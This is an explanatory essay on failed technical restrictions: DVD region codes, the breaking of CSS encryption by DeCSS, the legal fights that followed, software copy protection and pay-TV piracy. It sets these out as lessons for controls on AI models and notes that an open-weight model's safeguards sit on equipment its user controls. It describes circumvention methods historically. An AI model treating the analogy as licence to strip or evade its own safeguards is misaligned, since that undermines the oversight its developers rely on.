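# Technical restrictions that failed: DVD region codes, copy protection and the Clipper chip, and what they suggest for controls on AI models

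## What a technical restriction is and how it can fail

A technical restriction is a limit that a company or government builds into a product to prevent a use its owner may want. Such limits became common in the 1980s, first in software and later in discs, players and chips. DVD region codes are among the best known. A film fan in the United States who orders a Hong Kong action film from abroad can put an undamaged disc into a working player and see only the words "Playing Of This Disc Prohibited By Area Limits", a message that Sony explains to owners of its players. The disc is coded 3, for a region that includes Hong Kong, and the player is coded 1, for the United States and Canada. The two numbers have to match, according to Disney's *Why do I get a "Region Code Error" when trying to play*. The fan may have no domestic disc to buy instead. *Region Control Demystified*, a Stanford student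 project, expected that quite a few Japanese, Hong Kong and Italian films would never come out in the United States.

In March 2009 President Obama gave the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, 25 DVDs of Hollywood films. All of them were for region 1, and Brown had no multi-region player, Channel 4's *Obama and Browns gifts have different fates* reported. When Brown sat down to watch, the words "wrong region" appeared on the screen, according to a Telegraph story quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama in Europe*. Nothing had malfunctioned. The restriction blocked Brown even though he had no plan to copy anything. Film studios traditionally released a film in the United States first and in Europe later, which saved on physical film prints and limited the loss if the film flopped. Region codes supported this practice, the security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) explains in *Copyright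 and DRM*.

The enforcement point is the place where a product makes such a check. For region codes, it is the disc player. For some expensive engineering software of the 1980s, it was a dongle, a small device that had to be plugged into the computer before the program would run. It can also be a server in the seller's building. Circumvention means using the product in a way the restriction is meant to prevent, by breaking the restriction or going around it.

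### Ciphers, keys and brute force

Many technical restrictions rest on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right secret can read it. The scrambling procedure is called the cipher, and the secret number that locks and unlocks the data is called the key. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of one of the simplest ciphers, used by Julius Caesar, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Caesar's key was 3, so A became D and B became E. Modern ciphers are far more elaborate, but they still combine a procedure with a key. Designers generally assume that an opponent knows the procedure, so all the secrecy should rest on the key, which is easier to change.

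A session key is a key for temporary use. Two telephones might agree on a new one for each call, so that anyone who learns it can decrypt only that call. A checksum is a short value that the sender computes from a message and sends with it, so that the receiver can repeat the computation and see whether anything has changed. Suppose the message is 3, 1, 4, 1 and the checksum is the sum, 9. If the digits arrive as 3, 1, 5, 1, they add up to 10 and the receiver can detect the error. A checksum protects well against accidental changes but less well against deliberate ones, because someone who alters the message may be able to alter the checksum to match, as Shirey warns.

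Brute force, the crudest way to defeat a cipher, means trying possible keys until one works. Caesar's cipher has only 25 useful keys for a 26-letter alphabet, so a person can try them all by hand. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares the method to opening a safe by dialing one combination after another. Cryptographers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second needs about 13 days to try them all. On average it finds the right key halfway through, after six or seven days.

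The table shows the same calculation for two longer keys. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in the 1970s, has a 56-bit key. Skipjack, the cipher in the US government's Clipper telephone chip, has an 80-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them at a million a second |
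|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,300 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 million billion billion | about 38 billion years |

A million keys a second was already a modest search speed in 1996. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 plug-in card with a programmable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average. They also reported that two French graduate students had found one in a few days using idle university computers. Adding machines shortens the search proportionally, because each can try a different share of the keys.

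Key length also sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, since there may be a shortcut. Anderson found one in 1985 in a type of cipher that European pay television used. Its 60-bit key filled two strips of memory, one of 31 bits and one of 29. The designers expected an attacker to guess both together. Anderson guessed only the contents of the first strip, used the scrambled output to work out what the second would have to contain, and discarded the guess as soon as two bits contradicted each other. That cut the search from 2^60 possibilities to 2^31. At a million guesses a second, the search would take about 36 minutes instead of about 36,500 years.

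### A lock in the hands of the person it restricts

Encryption normally protects two people who trust each other from a third. When a customer sends a credit card number to a shop, encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading it, but doesn't limit what the shop does with it. When a studio sells an encrypted film, the customer is both the intended recipient and the attacker. The writer Cory Doctorow drew this contrast in Craphound's *DRM talk for HP research* (2005); DRM, or digital rights management, is the industry's name for technical restrictions on media.

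Doctorow had put the argument to Microsoft's researchers a year earlier. In Doctorow (2004), *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Alice sells Bob an encrypted DVD and a player. Bob has paid to watch the film, so the player has to be able to decrypt it, which requires a key. Bob now has the encrypted film, the player that decrypts it and the key in his living room. The difficulty of getting the key out of the player keeps him from using them as he likes.

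That difficulty can be slight on an ordinary personal computer. A copy-protected program of the 1980s typically ran a short routine at startup to look for a dongle or a specially prepared disk. An owner with a debugger, a tool that steps through a program one instruction at a time, could find and delete the calls to that routine. Anderson recalls that many hobbyists did this for sport and raced to put the unprotected versions online. When record companies later asked for restrictions on music files, the computer industry replied that such restrictions were intrinsically impossible on a general-purpose machine.

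"Impossible" is too strong for restrictions in general, though, because an attacker who has the device may still find that breaking it isn't worth the effort. Pay-television companies eventually built secret ciphers into the circuitry of their smartcards, so that an attacker had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates under a microscope, and only a handful of laboratories could still do it. For software, a 2001 result by Boaz Barak and colleagues suggests that no tool can disguise programs with strong and lasting protection, but Anderson points out that imperfect disguise may still be good enough for some purposes.

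It is hard to find out in advance how good a technical restriction is. Anderson notes that a tester who fails to extract a key in two weeks has proved nothing about someone who will try for a month. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, was also wary of public contests in which companies invite hackers to attack their products.

The surest remedy is to enforce the restriction where the customer can't reach it. If an essential part of a program runs only on the seller's server, the customer's machine holds no check to delete. Anderson suggested in 2008 that software delivered this way "may be the ultimate copyright protection", and by 2020 reported that the industry had converged on it.

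### Four ways to fail

The restrictions on European pay television in the 1990s failed in two ways at once. The broadcaster scrambled the picture, and a smartcard in the viewer's set-top box supplied a new key about every half second to unscramble it. If a subscriber stopped paying, the broadcaster sent out a message, addressed to that subscriber's card, to make it stop supplying keys.

Commercial pirates broke the mechanism. They probed the chips inside genuine cards, extracted the secrets and sold clones, usually within months of each new card. Some hobbyists went around it instead. They put a computer between the card and the box and ran a program called a blocker, which discarded any message telling the card to switch off. They could then cancel their subscriptions and keep watching, without cracking a cipher or copying a card. Blaze and colleagues had this sort of workaround in mind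 when they remarked that it is "easier to walk around a tree than climb up and down it". It worked because the channel carried only about ten control messages a second, too few to keep renewing permission for millions of paying customers, so operators mostly sent cancellations, which the blocker could discard.

A restriction can also fail because nobody adopts it. With Windows Server 2003, Microsoft launched a system that was meant to let a document's author control it after sending it. For example, a recipient might be able to read an email but not copy it, and the email might vanish after a month. Corporate customers disliked being tied so closely to one supplier, and Microsoft could not get the supporting parts of its operating system to work.

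In other cases the owner withdraws the restriction. By the late 1980s most sellers of mass-market business software had dropped copy protection. Hobbyists were breaking the protection, but it also interfered with customers' backups, and some people who tried a pirated copy went on to buy the program.

These failures often occur together, and one can lead to another, but they are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A more secure chip would have made the cards harder to clone, but it would not have persuaded companies to buy Microsoft's document controls.

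### Broken restrictions that still served their owners

A restriction that someone has broken may still do what its owner wanted. In 1981 Anderson worked for a firm that sold stock-control systems to retailers. Every few months the software stopped and displayed a fault number and a request to call technical support. The fault number was the customer's license number, encrypted. If the caller was from the licensed customer, the firm gave out a password that kept the system running for a few more months; if not, it sent a salesperson. Anyone who understood the scheme could have defeated it easily, but it worked because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who phoned the office.

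Pay-television companies had a harder time. By mid-1995 Sky, the main satellite broadcaster in Britain, was losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards. That was an expensive failure if the aim was to shut out every pirate, but less of one if the aim was to make most viewers pay, since Sky still collected most of its revenue. Anderson judged that this generation of scrambling lasted "(just) long enough". Partial success is less useful to a music publisher, because a single unprotected copy on a file-sharing network can supply everyone. The blog Freedom to Tinker called this pattern "break once, infringe anywhere".

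A restriction can also work tolerably well and still harm the people who asked for it. Record companies had pressed for limits on copying digital music, and Apple sold songs under a system called FairPlay, which it repaired when programs appeared that could unlock it. In January 2005 Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told a conference in Berlin that a technical link between two industries usually benefits the more concentrated one. Platforms were more concentrated than music, with three dominant companies against four large record firms and many independents. By the end of the year, Anderson writes, the record industry was asking officials in London and Brussels to restrain Apple, for instance by making it open FairPlay to others. Each case therefore has to be judged by what the restriction was for and whose purpose that was.

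### The cases in order

- 1980s: Software publishers sell programs on disks that ordinary copying cannot reproduce, and most later give up the practice.
- 1993: The US government announces the Clipper chip, which encrypts telephone calls but lets the government recover the keys.
- 1996: Electronics companies introduce the DVD, with region codes and an encryption system called CSS, the Content Scramble System.
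- 1996: Blaze and colleagues warn that the 40-bit keys in exported American software offer "virtually no protection".
- 1998: The United States makes it an offense to circumvent copyright protection, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.
- 1999: DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, appears online.
- 2000: The US government relaxes most of its limits on exported encryption.
- 2000: A music industry group offers $10,000 to anyone who can strip its copy protection, a contest that Schneier criticized.
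- 2005: Sony music CDs install hidden software on customers' computers, and Microsoft classifies it as malware.
- 2021: The chipmaker Nvidia begins selling graphics cards that slow down when they detect cryptocurrency mining.

An AI model's trained parameters are the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its safeguards are on equipment the user controls, like the key in a DVD player. A served model runs only on its provider's computers and people use it over a network, so the provider controls the point where restrictions are enforced.

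## DVD encryption: secret keys inside every player

Commercial DVDs are encrypted with CSS, the Content Scramble System, and every licensed player contains a key to it. Film studios wanted encryption because a digital copy is identical to its source, whereas a videocassette loses quality each time it is copied. The studios would not have released films on DVD without copy protection, according to the Supreme Court of California's ruling in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), one of the later lawsuits over CSS. Two electronics companies, Toshiba and Matsushita, developed the system, and manufacturers could license it from October 1996. *Copyright and DRM* recounts that arguments over copy protection had delayed the launch of the DVD and that the industry added CSS at the last minute.

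### From the player's key to the film

CSS uses three kinds of key, each 40 bits long. Manufacturers build player keys into their players. Each disc has a disc key, and a title key unlocks the film. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how the keys work together, based on program code that had appeared online.

The disc doesn't hold its disc key in readable form. It holds 409 encrypted copies, one for each player key, so that any licensed player can open at least one of them. A landlord could do something similar by hanging 409 lockboxes beside a front door, each with its own combination and each containing the same door key. When someone inserts a disc, the player goes through these steps:

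1. It takes the encrypted copy that matches its own player key, say number 213, and decrypts it to get a candidate for the disc key.
2. It checks the candidate. The disc also holds the disc key encrypted with itself, a value that Stevenson calls the hash. The player decrypts the hash with the candidate, and if the result equals the candidate, the candidate is right. If not, the player tries another of its keys.
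3. It uses the disc key to decrypt the title key.
4. It reads the film in blocks of 2,048 bytes. The first 128 bytes of each block are unencrypted. The player mixes some of them with the title key to make a key for that block, and unscrambles the rest.

This arrangement let hundreds of manufacturers make players for the same discs without learning each other's keys. But an outsider who obtained any one of those keys could decrypt every disc.

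### The conditions that came with a key

Manufacturers paid little for the keys. The license carried no royalty, only an administrative fee of one million yen (about $9,200 at the time) for each category of business a company wanted to enter, out of twelve. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave these figures in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the first full ruling on CSS.

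Manufacturers gave up some freedom in how they designed players. They had to keep the keys and the cipher secret, and they could not build a player with a digital output usable for copying. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), they also had to stop the film's data from passing from a DVD drive to a recording device inside the computer. Companies that wrote player software had to disguise their code to make it hard to reverse-engineer. DeCSS Central's *Artificial Restrictions*, a page by an opponent of CSS, also blamed the license for region codes and for copyright warnings that viewers could not skip.

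The license mattered as much as the cipher. A machine has to decrypt a film whether it only plays the film or also copies it, so encryption alone could not allow playback and prevent copying. To get a key, a company had to agree in the license not to build machines that copy films, and without a key it could not legally sell a player at all.

In 1999 no licensed DVD player ran on Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone may read and change. The license required player makers to hide their code, which conflicted with Linux programmers' practice of publishing theirs. As computers with DVD drives replaced those with CD drives in shops, Linux users who wanted to watch DVDs had to break CSS or move to Windows, and *Copyright and DRM* concludes that it was only a matter of time before someone worked the system out. The license and Linux were perhaps not completely incompatible, since two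 companies were planning licensed players for Linux by the summer of 2000, but CSS had already been broken by then.

### The break in 1999

Linux users had set up a forum for getting past CSS. By July 1999 people on the technology news site Slashdot were discussing code that someone had extracted from a DVD player program. In late September Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player program and found the cipher and the keys.

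Xing Technology made the program. Like every player, it had to contain a key, and Xing had not hidden the key well enough. Customers reverse engineered the program, working backward from the finished product to find out how it worked, even though Xing's terms of use forbade this.

Johansen and the others used what they had found to write DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. A version that computers could run appeared online on October 6, 1999, and the source code, which programmers can read, followed on about October 25. Both contained Xing's key, according to a statement by John Hoy, president of the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which had taken over CSS licensing. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) summarizes that evidence.

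DeCSS was easy to use. The user put a disc in the drive and chose the files, and the program saved an unencrypted copy on the hard disk. An expert for the studios decrypted a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The decrypted film took up several gigabytes, but a free program called DivX could shrink it to about 650 megabytes, small enough to fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar. The expert spent another 10 to 20 hours getting the sound back in sync with the picture.

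### Stevenson's shortcuts

With the source code public, anyone could study the cipher. By October 30 Frank Stevenson had posted three attacks on it, which *More on CSS* (Stevenson, 1999) lists in order.

The cipher uses two shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at a time. At each step, a simple rule determines the new bit at the end from some of the others. CSS loads 16 bits of the 40-bit key into the first register and the remaining 24 into the second, and adds one fixed bit to each. Each register produces a stream of bytes, and the player uses the sum of the two streams to unscramble the data.

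In Stevenson's attack, the attacker knows six bytes of that total and guesses only the 16 bits in the first register, rather than all 40 bits. If the first known byte is 200 and the guess would make the first register produce 150, the second register must have produced 50. Three such subtractions reveal the second register's entire contents. The attacker then runs both registers forward for three more bytes and compares them with the remaining three known bytes. A wrong guess almost always fails this comparison, and there are only 65,536 (2^16) guesses to try. Anderson had broken the European pay-television cipher in the same way.

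When CSS encrypts keys, it adds a further mixing step, which Stevenson could undo with 256 guesses if he had a key in both its encrypted and decrypted forms. Anyone with Xing's player key could get both by using it to decrypt the disc key on a disc. The same disc also held that disc key encrypted under all the other player keys, so one leaked player key led to the rest. A programmer on a Linux video mailing list had described this weakness on October 26, in *CSS key generation analysis* (1999). Stevenson reported a "deluge" of player keys after he posted his method.

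Stevenson's last attack required no player key. Each disc carries a hash that players use to check whether they have the right disc key. In principle, an attacker could use the same hash to test all 2^40 possible disc keys. Stevenson instead guessed the first register's 16 bits and one byte from the mixing step, which left two possibilities for one of the second register's bytes. That makes 65,536 × 256 × 2 combinations, or 2^25, about 33.6 million. For each one, he looked up the rest in a prepared table. A quick test discarded all but about one in 256, leaving some 131,000 candidates to check against the hash.

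The table again assumes a million steps a second.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Steps | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force on the disc key | The disc | 2^40, or 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Stevenson's attack on the hash | The disc | 2^25, or 33.6 million | 34 seconds |
| Stevenson's attack on the registers | Six bytes of the cipher's output | 2^16, or 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
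| Stevenson's attack on the mixing step | One key, encrypted and decrypted | 2^8, or 256 | 0.0003 seconds |

The times are only a guide, because a step in one attack may take longer than a step in another. Stevenson did time the attack on the hash, which took less than 18 seconds on an ordinary 450-megahertz PC. At the same time per step, trying all 2^40 keys would have taken almost a week. *Copyright and DRM* puts the key's effective length at only 16 bits, which is right for an attacker who already knows some of the cipher's output. For an attacker who starts with only a disc, the effective length is 25 bits.

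### Which weakness did the damage

The most obvious fault was the short key. The designers chose 40 bits so that manufacturers could export players under American rules, and Stevenson learned from correspondents that others had already found keys by brute force. But the programmers who wrote DeCSS did not have to search for a key, because they could read one out of Xing's program, and they could have read a 128-bit key in the same way.

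Keeping the design secret also did harm, because it excluded people who might have found its faults before the launch. Outsiders found serious faults within days of seeing the code. Stevenson took this as more evidence that "security through obscurity is an unworkable principle". With a better cipher, the other player keys would probably have stayed secret after Xing's leaked, but Xing's key would still have opened every disc in the shops.

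A leak was likely because hundreds of companies held keys, and the system's secrecy depended on the least careful of them. Software players added to the risk, since anyone could buy one and examine it on a home computer.

In principle, studios could have responded to the leak by leaving Xing's encrypted copy of the disc key off new discs, so that the leaked key no longer opened them. The designers of Blu-ray later relied on this method, called revocation. On DVDs, it would have locked Xing's paying customers out of new films until Xing gave them a new key, and it would not have protected discs already sold. By the end of October 1999 it was pointless, because many other player keys were circulating and the attack on the hash used none of them.

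The only remaining option was to replace the whole system. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who heard the studios' case in New York, compared publishing DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination to a bank vault. Kaplan noted that a bank can reset its lock, but a new encryption system for DVDs might have made existing players obsolete, and by then more than five million American households owned one.

The exposed key started the break, and the weak cipher made it irreversible. With a stronger cipher, the studios could have saved the system by cancelling that one key for new discs. The failure would still have been costly, because discs already released would have lost their protection.

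### Section 1201 and the New York case

The studios also had legal protection from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out an international copyright treaty. The act added section 1201 to American copyright law, which separately bans circumvention and the tools for it.

The first ban covers circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The House Judiciary Committee compared this to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. The second ban covers offering or providing a tool for circumventing such a measure, if the tool's main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. A similar ban covers tools for defeating measures that let a customer see a work but prevent copying. Violators face civil suits and, in some cases, criminal penalties.

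Congress also included exceptions for encryption research, security testing, some library uses, and reverse engineering to make programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people whose lawful uses the first ban would harm. Those exemptions cover the act of circumvention but not the supply of tools, so a person may be allowed to bypass a protection even though nobody is allowed to supply them with a tool to do it.

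In January 2000, eight studios used the ban on tools to sue Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. Corley had put an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website in November 1999, with the program attached. Corley said that leaving out the program would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. The studios soon won a temporary order against posting the program. Corley took it down but kept linking to other sites that had it, and by July the list had grown to nearly 500 links.

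Corley's side argued that a weak 40-bit cipher does not "effectively" control access to anything. Kaplan rejected this as a misreading of the law, under which the test is what a measure does in ordinary use, not how strong it is. If only unbreakable measures qualified, the law would protect only those that didn't need it. A technical restriction with legal backing can therefore remain legally enforceable after it has been broken.

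The defense also said that DeCSS existed so that people could watch DVDs on Linux. Johansen testified that he had written it for Windows only because Linux could not yet read the DVD's file system. Kaplan did not believe that a Linux player was the sole purpose, though the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit later thought, from the record, that Johansen seemed to be trying to build one. This made no difference to the case against Corley, because the ban on tools applies whatever the author's motive. The exception for reverse engineering did not cover Corley either, because he had done no reverse engineering and had offered the program to everyone.

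A harder objection concerned fair use, the doctrine that lets people use parts of a copyrighted work for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Kaplan, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, accepted that CSS could block such uses, such as a film professor putting scenes from two films on one disc for a lecture. But the studios had sued Corley for supplying a tool, not for infringing copyright, and Congress had deliberately not made fair use a defense to that claim. Kaplan acknowledged that this left people without technical skills unable to make fair use of encrypted films, but he regarded the choice as one for Congress.

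In August 2000 Kaplan permanently barred Corley from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. Corley appealed on free-speech grounds and lost in November 2001. The appeals judges agreed that computer code can be speech, comparing it to a recipe, which is speech even though following it requires an oven. Kaplan had also accepted that code can be speech, but had held that Congress could regulate what a program does as opposed to what it communicates. The judges also rejected the argument that buying a DVD gives the buyer the copyright owner's authority to decrypt it, holding that the buyer has authority only to view the film. Section 1201 thus survived its first constitutional challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

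### A trade secret on T-shirts

In California, DVD CCA turned to trade secret law. It sued Andrew Bunner and many others who had posted or linked to DeCSS, arguing that the program disclosed its trade secrets. California law protects a trade secret only while it remains secret, so DVD CCA had to act quickly.

The film industry did not move fast enough to stop DeCSS from spreading. Between November 4 and November 23, 1999, its lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites take the program down, and about 25 of the sites disappeared. When DVD CCA sued on December 27, it knew of at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries that had carried the program or linked to it, and about 93 were still doing so. The lawsuit prompted programmers to spread the code further. They handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for the best way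 to distribute it.

The trial judge nevertheless ordered Bunner and the others in January 2000 to stop publishing DeCSS. The judge reasoned that if posting a trade secret online ended its legal protection, thieves would have every incentive to post what they stole as widely as they could. An appeals court overturned the order on free-speech grounds. In August 2003 the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision, holding that the order did not violate free-speech rights if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back to determine whether it did. California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, had argued before the court in person. His office's *Attorney General Lockyer Applauds Supreme Court Ruling Upholding Law Protecting Trade Secrets* (2003) cites the "devastating impact" that piracy could have on the state's film and technology industries.

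DVD CCA then tried to drop the suit, but the California Court of Appeal ruled anyway because the question might come up again. In February 2004 it reversed the order against disclosure. DVD CCA had no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program, and hundreds of sites had carried the program by the time DVD CCA went to court, so the order could no longer keep CSS secret.

The court accepted that a secret could survive a brief or obscure posting online, because the posting might not reach the people who could use it. It also did not rule that Bunner had done nothing wrong. The judges were troubled that an anonymous person with no money could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to sue. They also found the evidence about how Johansen had got the keys very thin, and noted that California does not treat reverse engineering by itself as an improper way to learn a secret.

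### Johansen's acquittal in Norway

Norway's economic crime unit charged Johansen after a request from the Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade body, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Norwegian Teenager Jon Johansen Acquitted in DVD Case* (2003). Norway had no equivalent of section 1201, so prosecutors relied on section 145(2) of the Criminal Code. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) explains that this section makes it a crime to break a security measure to gain unlawful access to data.

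The question was therefore whether Johansen's access was unlawful. An Oslo court acquitted him on January 7, 2003. The prosecutors appealed and asked for a suspended sentence of 90 days, according to InformationWeek's *Acquittal Of Norway DVD Hacker Upheld* (2003). Borgarting Appellate Court's *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003) records hearings from December 2 to 11. On December 22 the court acquitted him again and accepted that he could copy DVDs he had bought.

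The remaining charge was that Johansen had helped others break the law by publishing the program. The prosecutors had not shown that anyone had used DeCSS to copy films they had acquired unlawfully. According to an account published by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court agreed that people might do so, but held that this was not enough to convict him as long as DeCSS also had a lawful use. EDRi's *Norway* (2004) reported that the prosecutors dropped the case on January 5, 2004.

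The New York court had treated lawful uses of DeCSS as irrelevant, while the Norwegian court treated them as decisive. The program was the same in both cases, but the United States had banned circumvention tools themselves and Norway had not. A company that relies on the law to make up for a weak technical restriction has to win in every country where someone might host the tool, which the studios failed to do.

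### What the law stopped

The American orders stopped Corley from distributing DeCSS but did not stop other people. Kaplan knew that the program would remain available elsewhere, and hoped that the ruling would at least deter others. *Copyright and DRM* argues that the legal campaign as a whole spread DeCSS further, because people saw the orders as censorship and responded by putting the program into songs and onto websites outside the United States.

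The law had more effect on businesses. A company that sells DVD players has an address, as well as assets and products that a court can seize, so it cannot build its business on DeCSS without inviting a lawsuit. To sell a player, it still needs a license and has to accept the conditions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers worked on the defense in both American cases, argues that this is the law's real function. It says restrictions such as CSS have been a "total failure" at preventing piracy, and that studios keep them to control what lawful manufacturers may offer. Its example is a home jukebox that stores a customer's own DVDs and plays them in any room. Studios sued companies that tried to sell such products.

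The studios' case starts with the more than 4,000 titles they had released on DVD in the United States by 2000. They had refused to release any without protection. DVDs brought in about 35 percent of Warner Brothers' home-video revenue. The studios also had evidence of copying. Their expert found someone in an online chat room willing to swap *The Matrix* for *Sleepless in Seattle*, and an investigator downloaded between five and ten films that had come from DVDs. Kaplan expected the damage to grow as home connections became faster.

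The studios' side was wrong in its broadest claim. DVD CCA had told the California court that the copying DeCSS made possible was "fatal to the DVD video format". Yet by 2008, nine years after the program became available to download, Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

That does not show that the encryption or the law was useless. Slow connections protected the studios for some of those years. A home modem running at its full rated speed of 56 kilobits a second would have taken about 26 hours to send a film that DivX had shrunk to 650 megabytes, and about a week to send a typical film without that compression. The studios also conceded at trial that they had no direct evidence of any particular person decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet, so it is hard to say how much copying the program caused or how much more there would have been without CSS.

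The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues persuasively about whom the law affected most, but it treats controlling manufacturers and preventing copying as more separate than the evidence supports. Most people who bought a DVD player never looked for a decryption program. Many of them would probably have used a copy button if their player had come with one, but the license stopped law-abiding companies from selling players with that button.

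## DVD region codes: a marking that players were asked to obey

The license that kept copy buttons off DVD players also required players to check each disc's region code. The code is a marking that does not scramble the film, so a licensed player that skips the check can still play the disc. The restriction therefore depended on manufacturers building in the check and on owners not disabling it.

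### Release dates, prices and six regions

The studios publicly justified the codes as a way to protect staggered releases. A film's American DVD might be ready for sale by the time the film opened in Tokyo. Without region codes, the studio would have to delay the DVD until the film had left cinemas everywhere, or let imported discs compete with Japanese cinemas. Protecting staggered releases is the only reason that DVD CCA, which licenses CSS, gives on its website, according to *Region Codes and the Territorial Mess* (Yu, 2012). Yu, a legal scholar, adds some practical reasons for staggering releases. Actors can't promote a film in every country at once, dubbing takes time, and a summer film released worldwide on the July 4 weekend would reach Australia in the middle of winter.

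The studios also considered prices when they drew the region map. *Regional Lockout* (Elkins, 2015), a history of geographic restrictions on entertainment, describes a studio memo on why Mexico and the United States were put in different regions. One reason was that DVDs would be cheaper in Mexico and the studios did not want those discs sold in the United States. Hollywood had wanted eight geographic regions, but in September 1996 the manufacturers agreed in principle to six.

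| Region | Main territories |
|---|---|
| 1 | United States and Canada |
| 2 | Most of Europe, Japan, the Middle East, South Africa |
| 3 | South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Southeast Asia |
| 4 | Latin America, Australia, New Zealand |
| 5 | Russia, India, most of Africa |
| 6 | China |

Region 7 was a spare, and Region 8 was for aircraft and cruise ships.

The map is a poor tool for setting prices by income. Region 4 puts Australia together with Haiti, and Region 5 combines India and Russia with some of the poorest countries in Africa. Yu concludes that staggered release is the only convincing justification for the codes. But staggered release can't explain why studios put codes on old films, such as a James Bond film from the 1960s. The way studios sold rights may explain those better, because a local distributor would pay more for exclusive rights to a territory if discs from elsewhere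 could not compete there.

### One bit for each region

The marking fits in a single byte, a group of eight bits, with one bit for each region. A 0 means that players set to that region may play the disc, and a 1 means that they may not. By convention the lowest-numbered region is on the right, so a disc for Region 1 alone carries the byte 11111110:

| Region | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
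| Bit on the disc | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The DVDs that President Obama gave Gordon Brown were for Region 1. A British player is set to Region 2, so it reads the second bit from the right of the disc's region code, finds a 1 and shows an error message. An American player reads the bit on the far right, finds a 0 and plays the film. A disc for both Europe and Australia, Regions 2 and 4, would carry the code 11110101, and a disc for the whole world would carry 00000000.

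Nothing prescribed how a player should compare its own region with the disc's. A contributor to *EFF Question "Tech" 1* (Warren, 2000), a set of technical notes on DVDs, suspected that there were "as many different methods as there are players". This helped the studios in one way, because a trick that unlocked one model of player might not work on another, whereas a single program could defeat CSS for every disc on any computer. The lack of a prescribed method also let each manufacturer decide how hard its own check would be to remove.

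### Players, drives and firmware

To save money, manufacturers generally built the same hardware for the whole world and set the region at the end of production, so changing the setting later could remove the restriction. Owners could do this in the setup menu on some players and with a switch inside the case on others. Many players accepted a code typed on the remote control, and websites listed the codes by model. A few players needed new components. Technicians in Australia charged $50 to $300 to modify a player, according to a commissioner at the country's competition regulator cited in the Los Angeles Times' June 2001 report *EU Looking at Studios’ DVD Prices for Europe*. NASA paid a British company to modify the portable players it sent to the International Space Station, whose crew came from several regions.

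Early computer drives did not check region codes. They passed the disc's contents to the computer, where the player program or the operating system was supposed to compare the disc's code with the region the owner had set. Under the rules, the owner could set the region only once. But a program that left out the comparison could play discs from any region, and several free programs left it out.

After the specifications changed in 2000, new drives stored the region in their firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive, and let the owner change it up to five times. After the fifth change the region became permanent, even if the owner moved the drive to another computer. Elkins notes that the new specifications helped computer manufacturers and customers who moved abroad, but also made the restriction harder to avoid.

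The region check in newer drives was still software on equipment the customer owned. Programmers wrote replacement firmware that made a new drive behave like an old one, or that reset the count of region changes whenever the computer was switched on. Installing this firmware could void the warranty, and many owners would not have known it existed. Moving the check into the drive made it harder and riskier to circumvent, but not impossible.

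Computer drives also caused trouble for people with no interest in circumvention. According to Computerworld's *ACCC steps up DVD investigation*, an Australian named Chris Thomas played a Region 1 disc on a laptop and found the drive locked to Region 1. At the University of Utah, a language instructor asked whether the computer labs could show DVDs bought overseas. *Region Free DVD Conversion* (Moriyasu, 2006) reports that region-free players for every lab would have cost too much for the few people who needed them, and that a single player would have limited how many discs a class could watch at once. The alternative was to convert the labs' Macs.

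### Regional Coding Enhancement

In late 2000 the studios tried to shut out players that ignored region codes. Their method, Regional Coding Enhancement, first appeared on Columbia TriStar's American DVD of *The Patriot*. The region byte on such a disc permitted every region, so any player would start it, but the disc's own contents then restricted playback according to the player's region setting. A player set to Region 1 went on to the film, while any other setting led to a short video of a world map showing the regions, which looped endlessly and disabled the viewer's controls.

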